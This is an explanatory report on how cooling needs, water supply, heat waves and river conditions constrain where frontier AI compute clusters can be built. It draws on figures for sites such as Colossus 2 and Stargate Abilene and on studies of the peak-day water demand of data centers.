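# Water, heat and river levels as physical limits on where frontier compute can be built

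## Heat, water and power at a frontier computing site

Companies train the most capable AI models on frontier clusters, which are very large groups of specialized chips at a single site. A frontier cluster now draws from hundreds of megawatts of electricity to more than a gigawatt. A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, roughly the average use of a city like Seattle. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, which has to leave the site as fast as the power arrives, even on the hottest and driest days. Removing the heat and generating the power can both take water. Heat waves, low rivers and small municipal water systems therefore all affect where companies can build a cluster, but it is less clear whether they rule places out or only make building there slower and more expensive.

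### The largest sites

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, ranks Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, as the largest known site. The chips there belong to SpaceX's AI business, and the computers draw 1,246 megawatts (MW). Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana follows at 1,037 MW, then OpenAI's Stargate Abilene in Texas at 824 MW and Meta's Prometheus at 676 MW. Epoch bases its estimate for Colossus 2 on satellite imagery from October 28, 2026, and puts the site at about 1,680 MW including cooling and other overheads, and about 1.475 million H100-equivalents (Winer, 2026, *In ~30 days one single SpaceX data center will have more AI*).

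An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Methodology* calculates a site's total by adding up the peak 8-bit operations per second of all its AI chips and dividing by the H100's figure of 1.979 × 10¹⁵. Colossus 2 thus comes to about 2.9 × 10²¹ operations per second. H100-equivalents are not proportional to megawatts, because chips differ in efficiency. In a slightly older Epoch AI ranking, Abilene had 1.02 million H100-equivalents on 824 MW, while New Carlisle, with Amazon's own chips, had 818,000 on 1,037 MW. A site's megawatts determine how much heat it must shed, but they are a poorer guide than H100-equivalents to what its owner can train.

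Epoch says its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so a site estimated at 1,246 MW could plausibly be at 900 or 1,700 MW. The estimates are good enough to establish the rough size of the top few sites, but not their order. Growth is also clear. Colossus 2 stood at 239 MW in October 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Elon Musk wrote on December 6, 2026 that Colossus 2 would roughly double within about 30 days, but that is a goal. Winer reports that Epoch projects 1,776 MW for the first quarter of 2027.

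Governments care where these sites are because a state can most easily license, inspect, tax or shut down what is on its own territory, and because few states can power many such sites. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, the 30 gigawatts that US AI data centers might need by late 2027 equals about 5% of average power generation in the United States and 2.5% in China, but 50% in France and 90% in Britain. Rivals also compare themselves with each other site by site. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) puts Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia at about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. Location also matters to anyone monitoring AI development, perhaps to check compliance with an agreement, because they have to find a cluster before they can watch it. If heat and water confine large clusters to certain kinds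 of place, monitors have less ground to search.

### Why the electricity ends as heat

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, because the chip does no mechanical work and stores almost no energy. The current that switches its transistors warms them, and the signals that leave the building by optical fiber carry away a negligible share of the energy. Pumps, fans and power supplies add more heat. At full load, Colossus 2 would release about 1,680 megajoules of heat every second, enough to bring five tonnes of water from room temperature to a boil.

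The heat is also concentrated in a small space. According to Epoch AI, one Nvidia rack of 72 AI chips, a cabinet a little over two meters tall, uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as an ordinary data center rack. Liquid flowing through metal plates on the chips absorbs the heat and transfers it to outdoor equipment, which either evaporates water or blows air across closed pipes. Masanet (2026), in *Estimating data center water use*, stresses that the heat must be removed continuously to keep the machines within their operating temperatures.

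Epoch puts clusters' average power draw at 60–80% of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. Yearly water and energy totals follow that average, but a site's viability depends on whether its pipes, cooling equipment and power line can handle full load on the worst day.

### Measuring power and water

IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment alone draws. Epoch AI has calculated how power is divided at a typical site with recent Nvidia hardware. Of every 1,000 MW entering the site at full load, about 410 MW reach the AI chips. The rest of the server hardware brings the total to about 630 MW, and network switches and other computing equipment bring it to about 715 MW, which is the IT power. The other 285 MW go to cooling, lighting and electrical losses.

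Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a site's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use over the same period. A site that uses 1.2 billion kilowatt-hours in a year, 1 billion of them in its computers, has a PUE of 1.2. Google averaged 1.09 in 2025, while the Uptime Institute, an industry body, reports an average of 1.44 for data centers of 30 MW and up. Peak PUE is the same ratio at full capacity, and it tends to be a little higher because cooling uses the most electricity in summer. Colossus 2's peak PUE comes out at about 1.35. The peak figure matters more for siting. If a utility limits a site to 1,000 MW, the site can run 833 MW of computers at a peak PUE of 1.2 but only 714 MW at 1.4, so poor cooling conditions can reduce computing capacity by a seventh with the same power supply.

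Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the liters of water used at the site per kilowatt-hour of IT electricity. Amazon reports a WUE of 0.12 for 2025, against an industry average of 0.84, according to The Brockovich Report's *The Data Center Water Secret*. A cluster running at its full 1,000 MW of IT power uses 24 million kilowatt-hours a day. This would take 2.9 million liters of water at Amazon's rate and 20 million liters, or 5.3 million US gallons per day (MGD), at the industry average.

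Both rates are averages over a year and many sites, so they don't show how much water a site uses on hot days. The heat removed by evaporation gives a better estimate of the worst case. Evaporating a liter of water removes about two thirds of a kilowatt-hour of heat, so a cluster that sheds all its heat this way loses about 1.5 liters per kilowatt-hour. For 1,000 MW, that is about 36 million liters a day, or 9.5 MGD, not counting heat from overheads. Figures from different analysts may also not be comparable because, as Masanet notes, some count all the water a site takes in and others count only the part it does not return.

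Withdrawal is the water a site takes from a source, and consumption is the part that does not return to that source, mostly because it evaporates. If a cooling tower takes 10 million liters from a river, evaporates 8 million and returns 2 million to flush minerals out of the tower, it has withdrawn 10 million liters and consumed 8 million.

Cooling also depends on two temperatures. Air temperature is what an ordinary thermometer shows in the shade. Wet-bulb temperature, measured with a thermometer wrapped in damp cloth, is the lowest temperature that evaporation can reach in the same air. Desert air at 40°C and 20% relative humidity has a wet-bulb temperature of about 23°C, while muggy air at 35°C and 60% humidity has one above 28°C. Evaporative cooling therefore works better in the desert despite the hotter air, while equipment that relies on air alone works better in the muggy climate.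 Evaporation works best where water is most likely to be scarce, which complicates planning.

A power plant or line is derated when heat or lack of water reduces what it can deliver below its rated capacity. For example, a gas plant rated at 1,300 MW might serve a single cluster that needs 1,100 MW in spring and 1,200 MW on a hot afternoon, when cooling uses more power. If the same afternoon's heat derates the plant by 10%, it delivers 1,170 MW and the cluster is 30 MW short, although either change alone would have left enough power.

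Water stress is the ratio of water demand to renewable supply in a river basin. If demand is 400 million liters a day and renewable supply is 1,000 million, stress is 40%, and the fully evaporative cluster above would raise it to about 44%. The ratio describes a whole basin, usually over a year, so it can miss local shortages. For example, a town in a wet basin can have no water to spare in August because its treatment plant is too small.

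### How water limits a site, directly and indirectly

Water limits a computing site most directly through cooling. Municipal systems supply 97% of data centers' water in the United States, according to the Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026), so a town's pipes and treatment works can reach capacity before the river runs low. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026), a study of public water systems, finds that many US communities lack the spare capacity to meet data centers' peak withdrawals, especially on the hottest days. Operators can then use dry cooling, which releases heat to the air without evaporating water, but it generally needs more electricity at times when summer demand is already straining the grid.

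Data centers also use water indirectly, through the power plants that supply them. Coal and nuclear plants, and many gas plants, boil water to drive a turbine and must then cool the steam back into water. This indirect use is much larger than direct use. ITIF, a Washington think tank, estimates that generating data centers' electricity consumes about 12 times as much water as cooling them. The Water Foundation's figures give a similar ratio: 17 to 19 billion gallons a year directly, compared with 211 billion indirectly in 2023. *Data centers’ hidden water footprint is linked to the grid* (Boudreau, 2026) reports an analysis by the nonprofit Ceres that reached a similar conclusion.

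The multiple is less certain than this agreement suggests. ITIF's indirect total includes evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs, and analysts disagree about how much of that evaporation to attribute to electricity. Masanet gives a US example in which the figure is 84 liters per kilowatt-hour under one convention and 4.32 under another.

Indirect water use would not be 12 times as likely as direct use to block a site, even if the multiple of 12 is sound. The indirect water is spread over many power plants, some of them hundreds of kilometers away, and if one runs short, the grid may be able to draw on others. A cluster supplied by a town's water main often has no second main. If a cluster relies on a few plants of its own, as Colossus 2 partly does on gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi, the risk depends on whether those plants can run at full output in a heat wave.

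### River flow, temperature and level

Problems with a river or reservoir can disrupt a power plant in more than one way, and news reports of "low water" often don't distinguish between them.

Some power plants use once-through cooling, which takes in river water, passes it through the plant once and returns it warmer. Masanet reports that power plants withdraw anywhere from zero to more than 200 liters per kilowatt-hour but consume less than 5. A 1,000 MW plant that withdraws 150 liters per kilowatt-hour needs about 42 cubic meters of river water every second, though it consumes less than 1.4. If the river's flow, the volume of water that passes each second, is only 30 cubic meters, the plant has to cut back.

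Water temperature can limit a power plant even when the river is nearly full. Warm water cools steam less well, which lowers output, and regulators in many countries cap how warm a plant may make the river, to protect fish. A nuclear plant generating 1,000 MW sheds about 2,000 MW as heat. Mixed into a flow of 200 cubic meters per second, that heat warms the river by 2.4°C. At half the flow, it warms the river by 4.8°C. Low flow therefore brings the river closer to the temperature limit, but a hot enough week can bring it to the limit without a drought.

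Water level is the height of the water's surface. An intake pipe sits at a fixed height, and once a reservoir drops below it, the pumps can't draw water, even if billions of liters remain. A hydroelectric dam's output is proportional to the flow multiplied by the height the water falls. If a lower reservoir level reduces that height from 100 meters to 80, the dam loses a fifth of its output at the same flow.

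Low river levels and warm water need different remedies. A deeper intake solves the first problem but not the second. Cooling towers reduce the water a plant withdraws and the heat it discharges into the river, but the plant consumes a larger share of the water it withdraws. An analyst who reads that a river is "too low" for a power plant has to find out whether the problem is level, flow or temperature before judging whether it is permanent.

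### Stop, delay or cost

A limit stops a project if there is no way to build or run a frontier cluster at the site that anyone would be willing to pay for. It delays a project if lifting it means waiting for a new pipeline, permit or power line. Otherwise it adds cost, because the operator can pay for a workaround within the ordinary construction schedule. Occasional throttling also belongs in this last category. Cutting a cluster's capacity by 10% for 100 hours a year reduces its annual computing by about 0.1%.

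Epoch estimates that a cluster's capital cost is about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including $26 billion for servers and networks. Spending another $500 million on cooling equipment or a pipeline would add only 1.3% to the cost of a one-gigawatt cluster, though a bill that size could ruin a small town's water utility. Delay is harder for a frontier developer to overcome, and a long enough delay is nearly as bad as not building at all. The power record doubles every ten months, or grows about fivefold in two years, so a cluster planned to match the record but opened two years late would be a fifth the size of the new leader.

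Whether a limit stops construction or only adds cost depends on the site's design and the size of the area considered. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists air-cooled chillers and air-cooled condensers as that site's cooling equipment, so a shortage of water for evaporation would not by itself have stopped the project. A limit that stops a project in one county may only add cost for the country if the developer can move to another county on the same grid.

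Politics makes it harder to tell where water physically limits construction. In the first quarter of 2026, local campaigns in the United States led to the cancellation of 20 proposed data centers worth $41 billion, according to the Water Foundation, and water was an often-cited concern. The cancellations do not show that the water would have run out, and another town on the same river might have approved the projects.

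## Choosing a cooling system for the local climate

Colossus 2 releases its heat without evaporating water, while many older data centers rely on evaporation. The choice between these methods depends on how hot and humid the local air gets and how cool the liquid reaching the chips has to be. Chipmakers have started to raise that temperature, and if the change spreads, the local climate will matter much less to where a frontier cluster can be built.

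### From the chip to the outdoor air

Masanet describes the three loops of fluid that usually carry heat out of a large data center. The chip loop carries heat from the metal plates on the chips out of the rack. A heat exchanger then passes the heat to water in the building loop, through thin metal walls that keep the two fluids apart. The outdoor loop takes the heat outside and releases it, nearly always to the air. Some designs leave out the building loop.

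At each heat exchanger, the liquid being cooled stays a few degrees warmer than the water cooling it, because heat flows only from warmer to cooler. Engineers call this difference the approach. *Project Deschutes* (Kabbani, 2025) describes the unit Google designed to sit between the chip loop and the building loop. It has an approach of 3°C, so building water at 27°C gives the chips liquid at 30°C. One unit moves 2 MW of heat and draws 74 kW, so moving a gigawatt of heat would take 500 units drawing a total of 37 MW.

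Without refrigeration, the liquid reaching the chips is always warmer than the outdoor air, or than the wet-bulb temperature if the site evaporates water. A site that needs colder liquid uses a chiller, which works like a refrigerator. Its compressor pumps heat from the cool water into a hotter fluid that can release it outdoors. *Data Center High-Temperature Liquid Cooling and Heat Reuse Techno-Economic Study*, a US government laboratory model by Becker, Sickinger and colleagues, assumes that a chiller moves 4.5 units of heat per unit of electricity. At that rate, removing a gigawatt of heat would take about 220 MW of electricity. Fans and pumps use far less, so designers mostly try to run the chillers as little as possible.

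### Why a closed loop can still use water

A closed loop recirculates the same fluid, but the phrase may describe only one of a site's loops. A liquid-cooled site's chip and building loops are always closed, yet the site can still evaporate millions of liters a day in an outdoor cooling tower. Masanet points out that even a closed outdoor loop can consume water, because some coolers spray water over the outside of the sealed pipes. Whether a site uses much water depends on how the outdoor loop releases its heat.

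Cooling loops that evaporate no water still have to be filled once. Masanet's rule of thumb is 0.5 to 1.5 million liters for the building loop of a 100 MW site. Oracle's *The facts about Project Jupiter water usage* (2026) gives a larger figure for its New Mexico campus, about 2.5 million gallons (9.5 million liters) for each of four buildings. Oracle expects to add at most 1,000 gallons a year after that. Operators also flush some loops occasionally, and many humidify the air in their computer halls to prevent static, but these uses are small compared with evaporation.

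### How much water evaporation takes

Evaporating a kilogram of warm water absorbs about 2.4 megajoules. A kilowatt-hour is 3.6 megajoules, so removing one kilowatt-hour of heat evaporates about 1.5 liters of water (3.6 ÷ 2.4). At that rate, removing a gigawatt of heat evaporates about 36 million liters a day, or 9.5 million gallons.

A cooling tower has to take in more than it evaporates, because operators also drain some water to flush out minerals before they form scale. The ratio of the intake to the drained water is the number of cycles of concentration. At *N* cycles,

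intake = evaporation × *N* / (*N* − 1).

At four cycles, removing a gigawatt of heat takes 36 × 4/3 = 48 million liters of water a day (12.7 MGD), of which 12 million liters are discharged. *Sustainable Data Centers* (Weller and Nichols, 2026) assumes three cycles, which raises the intake to 54 million liters a day. Hard or salty water allows fewer cycles, so a dry region that depends on brackish groundwater may need more water for the same heat.

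The real figure can be higher or lower. If the site runs chillers, the tower must also shed the compressors' heat, which adds about 22% at the efficiency Becker and colleagues assume. In cool weather, a tower sheds part of its heat by warming the air, so it evaporates less water. NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* puts conventional towers at 2.6 million gallons per megawatt per year, or 1.1 liters per kilowatt-hour. Becker and colleagues calculate 1.41 for Alexandria, Virginia. *Water Use Requirements for Data Centers in Texas*, from the University of Texas research consortium COMPASS, gives a range equivalent to 1.7 to 2.5. The physical estimate of 1.5 liters evaporated and 2 liters taken in falls within the range of these figures.

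### Ways to release the heat outdoors

A cooling tower sprays warm water through moving air, and the part that evaporates cools the rest. Becker and colleagues assume that a tower can bring water to within about 4°C of the wet-bulb temperature. A site that needs water at 32°C can therefore manage without chillers until the wet-bulb temperature passes 28°C.

A dry cooler is a large radiator with fans. Adiabatic assist adds a spray or wet pad that cools the incoming air on hot days, and the cooler runs dry for the rest of the year. Evaporation could in principle cool desert air at 40°C and 20% humidity to its wet-bulb temperature of 23°C. A pad that achieves 80% of that drop would cool the desert air to about 26°C, but it would cool muggy air at 35°C and 60% humidity only to about 30°C. A site with adiabatic assist can use little water over a year and still need a great deal in a hot week,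 so its peak-day demand on the local supply matters as well as its annual total.

Air-cooled chillers don't evaporate water. They have no sharp weather limit at ordinary temperatures, but as the air gets hotter, the compressor works harder and moves less heat, until the machine reaches its rated maximum and shuts off. Trane (2026), a chiller manufacturer, describes models with an extra coil that uses outdoor air to cool the returning water first, whenever the air is cooler than that water. If water leaves the chiller at 24°C and returns at 34°C, the compressors have less work to do whenever the air is below 34°C and can stop altogether in cold weather.

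Chillerless warm-water cooling uses the dry cooler alone. It works only if the chips accept liquid several degrees warmer than the hottest air.

Once-through cooling takes water from a river, lake or sea, uses it to carry away heat, and returns it warmer, as at a power plant. Removing a gigawatt of heat while warming the water by 10°C takes about 24 cubic meters per second, more than 50 times the volume a cooling tower would evaporate. The method fails when the source is too warm or too low. Epoch AI notes that the US Clean Water Act regulates the hot discharges. Few data centers use once-through cooling, and some of those use seawater.

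The electricity figures in the table are the assumptions of Becker and colleagues, except for once-through cooling.

| Method | Water evaporated at the site | Electricity, as a share of the heat | Weather that defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling tower without a chiller | About 1.5 liters per kWh | 2% | Wet-bulb temperature above 28°C, if the site needs water at 32°C |
| Dry cooler with adiabatic assist | None in cool weather, comparable to a tower in hot weather | About 4.5% | Humid heat |
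| Air-cooled chiller | None | 22%, and more in great heat | Air above the machine's rated maximum |
| Dry cooler alone | None | 4.5% | Air above 34–40°C, if the chips accept 45°C |
| Once-through | Almost none | Pumping only | A warm or low water source |

### The trade-off between energy and water

Evaporation saves electricity mainly by keeping the compressors off. Masanet compares simulations of data centers across 19 US climate zones and finds that dry designs generally have a higher PUE than evaporative ones. But using more water doesn't always save electricity. The simulated sites with the highest WUE blow cold air at their servers, chill water for most of the year and release the heat through open towers. They waste electricity as well as water, and could save some of each by using more outdoor air for cooling.

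COMPASS gives a PUE of 1.3 to 1.35 for cooling towers and 1.4 to 1.8 for dry cooling. A simulation by IES (2026), a company that makes building-modeling software, shows a smaller gap, with a PUE of 1.29 for water-cooled chillers and 1.38 for air-cooled ones, so water cooling uses 6.5% less total electricity. These are broad averages, and the gap widens on hot afternoons.

Weller and Nichols modeled those hourly changes for a 1 MW data center in dry El Paso and in humid Houston, assuming the computers ran at full load through every hour of a typical year. The cooling options included chillers combined with dry coolers, hybrid coolers that can add a water spray, or open towers. Water use varied widely with the hour, the season and the equipment.

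The temperatures in their model help explain why. They set the building water at 24°C. With the approaches that Becker and colleagues use, a tower can supply water at that temperature whenever the wet-bulb temperature is below 20°C, but a dry cooler, with an approach of 11°C, needs air below 13°C. El Paso has many hours when the air is warmer than 13°C but the wet-bulb temperature is below 20°C. At 30°C and 20% humidity, for example, the wet-bulb temperature is about 16°C, so a tower can do all the cooling while a dry-cooled site runs its compressors. The simulation probably understates the worst day because it uses a typical year, which leaves out the most extreme weather.

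*Small Bottle, Big Pipe* repeats a much larger estimate from another source, that evaporative cooling at planned campuses in Louisiana would cut electricity demand at the summer peak by 25 to 35%. A rough calculation suggests a saving of 17%. It assumes that electrical losses add 7% to the IT load, the figure Weller and Nichols use, and that evaporation removes the need for chillers altogether, which is optimistic in a humid state. Peak PUE is then about 1.09, compared with about 1.31 with chillers that move 4.5 units of heat per unit of electricity.

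The saving would reach 25% only if the chillers in the dry design managed just 2.8 units, which is believable for air-cooled machines on a very hot afternoon. A 35% saving would require fewer than 1.8, which suggests either poor equipment or a comparison with an older design. If the chips could be cooled with liquid warm enough for dry coolers alone, the saving would fall to about 2%. The lower end of the Louisiana range is therefore plausible, but only for equipment that needs cold water or cold air.

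Dry cooling usually saves water even after counting what power plants consume to generate the extra electricity, though some critics argue that this consumption cancels the benefit. In the same calculation, chillers use about 0.2 kilowatt-hours more than a tower for each kilowatt-hour of heat. Thermal power plants consume less than 5 liters per kilowatt-hour in the studies that Masanet reviews, so the added consumption is at most about 1 liter, while the tower would have evaporated 1.5 liters at the site. The power plant's water also comes from somewhere else, which may reduce demand on a town's small treatment plant.

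Power is often the scarcer resource for a frontier developer. With a 1,000 MW grid connection, the evaporative design in the calculation could run about 915 MW of computers and the chilled design about 765 MW. Chillers for a gigawatt would cost only about $230 million, or 0.6% of the cluster's capital cost, at 284 tons of cooling per megawatt and the $800 per ton that Becker and colleagues assume. Their prices are for small installations, so the figure is approximate, but the true cost would have to be many times higher to change a siting decision.

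### Whether hotter chips remove the trade-off

Nvidia's newest servers, the Rubin generation, accept liquid at up to 45°C and return it at about 55°C. Liquid cools every component, and the servers have no fans. Masanet uses the rule of thumb that a dry cooler can bring liquid to within 5°C of the air temperature, and concludes that one could supply these servers in air as hot as 40°C, which covers most climates for most of the year. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, went further at a trade show in early 2026, saying that at 45°C "no water chillers are necessary for data centers," according to Network World's *Raising the temp on liquid cooling* (2026).

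That depends on the approach. With the 11°C that Becker and colleagues assume for dry coolers, the limit drops from 40°C to 34°C. Their worst-day temperatures are 34.7°C for Miami, 35.7°C for Chicago and 36.8°C for Alexandria, so a 45°C system would fall slightly short in all three cities, though it would work in them with the smaller approach. An operator can narrow the approach by installing more coolers, so whether the system works depends largely on land and money. The heat exchanger next to the chips also lowers the limit. With the 3°C approach of Google's Deschutes unit, a limit of 40°C becomes 37°C.

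Huang's claim fails in the hottest cities. Network World notes that 45°C, or 113°F, is one degree Fahrenheit above the highest temperature in Las Vegas in 2025. A dry cooler with a 5°C approach would have produced liquid at about 49.4°C that day. A chiller would have had to remove the last 4.4 of the 10 degrees that the servers add, drawing nearly 100 MW for a gigawatt cluster. NVIDIA concedes that sites in some climates might need chillers for perhaps 1% of the year, or about 88 hours. Those hours add little to the annual electricity bill, but the operator still has to buy the chillers and secure the power to run them on an afternoon when the grid has the least spare capacity.

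Warmer coolant also leaves chips less room to heat up before they reach their temperature limit. A chip's temperature is roughly the coolant temperature plus the product of the heat the chip produces and the thermal resistance between chip and coolant. Suppose the memory next to a processor must stay below 95°C. Coolant at 45°C leaves 50 degrees of room and coolant at 30°C leaves 65, so the same metal plate can remove 30% more heat with the cooler liquid. Higher-power chips could therefore require operators to lower coolant temperatures again.

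Vertiv's *A roadmap for the future chip coolant temperature* reports that the cooling company and firms including AMD, Intel, Meta and Nvidia agreed on 30°C as the lowest coolant temperature that future chips should require. Vertiv reasons that an operator can easily run a building warmer than its design temperature, but running it colder requires slow and expensive rebuilding. Artman (2025), an AMD engineer's talk titled *Chip to data thermal resistance to support 30degC coolant*, still described the industry as converging on 30°C, and mentioned interest in warmer liquid for reusing heat and colder liquid for the densest AI racks. A developer who leaves out chillers because Rubin accepts 45°C is relying on several later generations to accept it too.

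Most of the installed fleet cannot use the higher temperature. Becker and colleagues write that most liquid-cooled systems still need water at 32°C or below. Nvidia's earlier liquid-cooled servers used liquid to cool the processors and air to cool the other parts. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that Abilene, with about a million H100-equivalents, uses B200 and B300 chips, which came before Rubin.

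The air-cooled parts of a hybrid server often determine how cold the building has to be. Weller and Nichols assume that these parts produce a fifth of the heat and are supplied with air at no more than about 29°C. Chilling only that fifth would take about 44 MW for a gigawatt cluster, compared with 220 MW for chilling everything. This saving requires separate warm and cool building loops, but Weller and Nichols note that one loop commonly serves both kinds of equipment.

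Epoch AI lists evaporative cooling towers at a 154 MW Google site that runs several types of the company's own AI chips, up to the seventh generation. The Deschutes specifications that Kabbani presents include flow, heat load and approach temperature but no supply temperature, so they don't establish that Google's chips can run on 45°C liquid. Google Cloud also offers a design called Brazos, which fits liquid-cooled racks into halls built for air cooling. Brazos moves heat from the liquid into the room air, which the building still has to cool.

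Andrew Chien, a University of Chicago computer scientist who studies data center efficiency, considers the move to 45°C water very important but zero water use unrealistic (Munis, 2026, *Nvidia says its new data center design will fix AI’s water problem*). Munis adds that the systems are expensive. The building's share of the cost may fall, though. Becker and colleagues compared two designs for a 1 MW site and found that the cooling equipment cost $572,000 with 32°C water and $178,000 with 50°C water, because the warmer design needed neither a chiller nor a tower. Water use fell from 1.41 liters per kilowatt-hour to zero, while PUE rose only from 1.02 to 1.06. Rubin doesn't allow water as warm as 50°C, so current hardware would get only part of the benefit in hot places.

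### A dry site, a humid site and a cold site

On a desert afternoon at 40°C, with a wet-bulb temperature of 23°C, a cooling tower produces water at about 27°C, which is cool enough for most liquid-cooled chips without refrigeration. A dry cooler produces liquid at 45°C to 51°C, which might be cool enough only for Rubin chips, and then only with generously sized equipment. A developer with older chips has to choose between evaporating roughly 9.5 million gallons of water a day per gigawatt and finding 220 MW or more to run chillers.

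Stargate Abilene, in dry West Texas, uses closed water loops that release their heat through air-cooled chillers, according to Crusoe's *An inside look at the Abilene AI data center* (2025). Epoch AI has identified the chillers, which have 24 fans each, in aerial images. Crusoe, the developer, says that builders rarely use this system at such a scale because it costs more to own and maintain, and that it accepted the extra cost to save water. Each of the eight buildings needs a million gallons to fill its cooling system and about 50,000 gallons a year for maintenance.

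With cooling towers, Abilene would evaporate about 7.8 million gallons a day at its full 824 MW of IT power, about as much water as it takes to fill the entire campus once. The chillers it uses instead need roughly 180 MW at the efficiency assumed above, and more in extreme heat. COMPASS describes dry cooling as unsuited to hot climates and dense racks, which is fair for halls that depend on air alone. Abilene has both, but dry cooling works there because liquid takes the heat from the chips and compressors make up for the hot air outside.

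At least six of OpenAI's seven US Stargate sites will use closed cooling loops that do not evaporate water, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. Epoch AI links the decision to public concern about water and expects it to save time but raise costs. Microsoft has also adopted a design without evaporation, which saves more than 125 million liters of water a year per data center, though ITPro's *Data center water consumption is skyrocketing* reports that the change increases power use. Companies with this much money have responded to a lack of cooling water in hot, dry places by buying more electricity rather than by ruling those places out.

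Evaporative cooling helps less at a humid site, even one with plenty of water. At 35°C and 60% humidity, the wet-bulb temperature is about 28.5°C, and a tower produces water at 32.5°C, just too warm for equipment that needs 32°C. The site therefore needs some chilling as well as evaporation. A dry cooler in the same air produces liquid at 40°C to 46°C, which suits Rubin unless the coolers are undersized. Warm-water cooling could therefore make the biggest difference in humid cities such as Houston, where evaporation helps little and the air seldom gets as hot as in the desert.

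In a cold region, an operator can cool even older chips without refrigeration for most of the year. A dry cooler with an approach of 11°C can supply water at 32°C until the air reaches 21°C, and one with an approach of 5°C can do so until the air reaches 27°C. Chillers might run on a few summer afternoons, and Rubin would not need them at all. But the operator has to protect the outdoor pipes from freezing, for example by adding glycol to the water.

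### Outages caused by heat

A cooling system whose design looks adequate on paper can still fail in a heat wave. In July 2022, when temperatures in London passed 40°C for the first time, cooling failures at Google and Oracle data centers interrupted their services, according to 快科技's *全球近八成算力受气候灾害威胁 极端高温重创AI数据中心运营* (2026), a Chinese news report. Smaller operators have had the same problem. In June 2026, during record heat, chillers stopped working at the data center of Queen Alexandra Hospital in Portsmouth, England, which disrupted digital services and forced the hospital to move some appointments and procedures, according to ServerNews' *Британская больница Queen Alexandra объявила о критическом инциденте* (2026).

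Both failures happened in a mild country. Builders of desert sites plan for 40°C because it occurs every summer, whereas equipment in southern England may face such a day once in its working life. The average climate is therefore a poor guide to this risk, and an analyst should instead compare a site's rated maximum temperature with the local record high plus a margin for future warming. The analyst should also allow for hot exhaust that drifts back into the coolers.

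Broader statistics are less useful. Hale (2026), in *The summer heat is hitting data centers hard*, reports that more than half of the world's data center capacity is at risk from rising temperatures, heat waves, drought and water stress. The Chinese report gives 79% for a list of hazards that also includes floods, wind and wildfire. These figures measure how much capacity is in exposed places, so a well-designed site in Phoenix would count as much as a badly designed one.

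Cold caused the known weather outage at Abilene. Winter weather disrupted the liquid cooling equipment and took several buildings offline for more than a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI scrap planned 600MW Abilene expansion*. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that problems with power and cooling equipment took the site offline for days at a time during its first winter. A campus that went fully offline for three days would lose about 0.8% of a year's computing. That is expensive at this scale and would disrupt a training run, but the operator can repair the equipment and protect it better before the next winter.

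## Checking whether the water supply can meet the hottest day

A cluster with evaporative cooling uses the most water in the same hot weeks as households and farms. The analyst therefore has to compare the site's peak demand with what the local system can spare at its own peak, and then check whether that water would still be available in a drought.

### Why annual totals mislead

Microsoft plans to use up to 8.4 million gallons of water a year at a campus in Wisconsin, or about 23,000 gallons on an average day. On the hottest days the campus could need 700,000 gallons a day, and at that rate it would use the year's water in 12 days. Its peaking factor, the highest day's use divided by the average day's, is about 30.

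These figures appear in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*. Yuelin Han, Pengfei Li, Adam Wierman and Shaolei Ren gathered public records of data centers' peak water use for the paper and found that the centers' peaking factors often reach 6 and sometimes exceed 10. A water system's other customers, taken together, usually have a factor of 1.5 to 2.5.

| Site or area | Cooling | Peaking factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
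| Data center in Phoenix, 2019 | Cooling towers | About 2.2 | Monthly data, scaled up |
| Campus in Iowa, 2022–2025 | Dry coolers with evaporative assist | At least 6.45 | Monthly data, scaled up |
| Data centers served by Prince William Water, Virginia, 2024 | Mixed | 10 | Daily measurements |
| Northern Virginia as a whole | Mixed | 3.5–3.7 | Estimate from utility data |
| Microsoft campus in Wisconsin | Evaporative assist for non-AI servers | About 30 | Plans |
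| Drug factory in Indiana | Not applicable | 1.06 | Plans |

Some of these numbers are more reliable than others. For Phoenix and Iowa, Han and colleagues had only monthly figures, so they multiplied the monthly peak by 1.5, the minimum adjustment in California's drinking-water rules. The Wisconsin factor compares a reserved maximum with a forecast average, and developers usually reserve more than they expect to use.

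A high factor can also come from a low average. Cooling towers evaporate water all year, so their use on the hottest day is only about twice the average. If the operator switches to coolers that use water only in hot weather, the annual total drops sharply while the peak may barely change. The town then needs the same treatment plant but sells far less water to pay for it. At a peak of 6 MGD, the town sells an average of 2.7 MGD to a site with a factor of 2.2, but only 1 MGD to a site with a factor of 6.

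Analysts seldom have figures for peak water use. Of the studies that Masanet assessed, one quantified the peak water capacity a data center needs and four others mentioned the issue briefly. Even annual totals can be hard to get. According to Fortune (2026), Google paid for a lawsuit by the city of The Dalles, Oregon, against a newspaper that had requested Google's water use figures. Google used 355 million gallons there in 2021, about a quarter of the city's total. Caltech's *State Legislative Proposals on Reporting on the Water Use of Data Centers* (2026) documents some state bills that would require operators to report water use on their peak day.

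### A national estimate of peak demand

Han and colleagues also estimate how much new water capacity US data centers will need between 2024 and 2030. They calculate

capacity = (IT energy per year × WUE ÷ consumed share ÷ 365) × peaking factor,

where the consumed share is the fraction of withdrawn water that evaporates. The WUE and the consumed share come from the 2024 sustainability reports of twelve companies. Five are hyperscale operators, which run very large data centers mainly for themselves, and they account for about 86% of that segment's IT load. The other seven are colocation companies, which rent space to tenants, and they cover only 22% of theirs. The average WUE is 0.55 liters per kilowatt-hour for the first group and 0.65 for the second, and nearly four fifths of the water evaporates in both. For the peaking factor, the researchers choose 4.5. Energy growth follows projections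 by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which they extend from 2028 to 2030.

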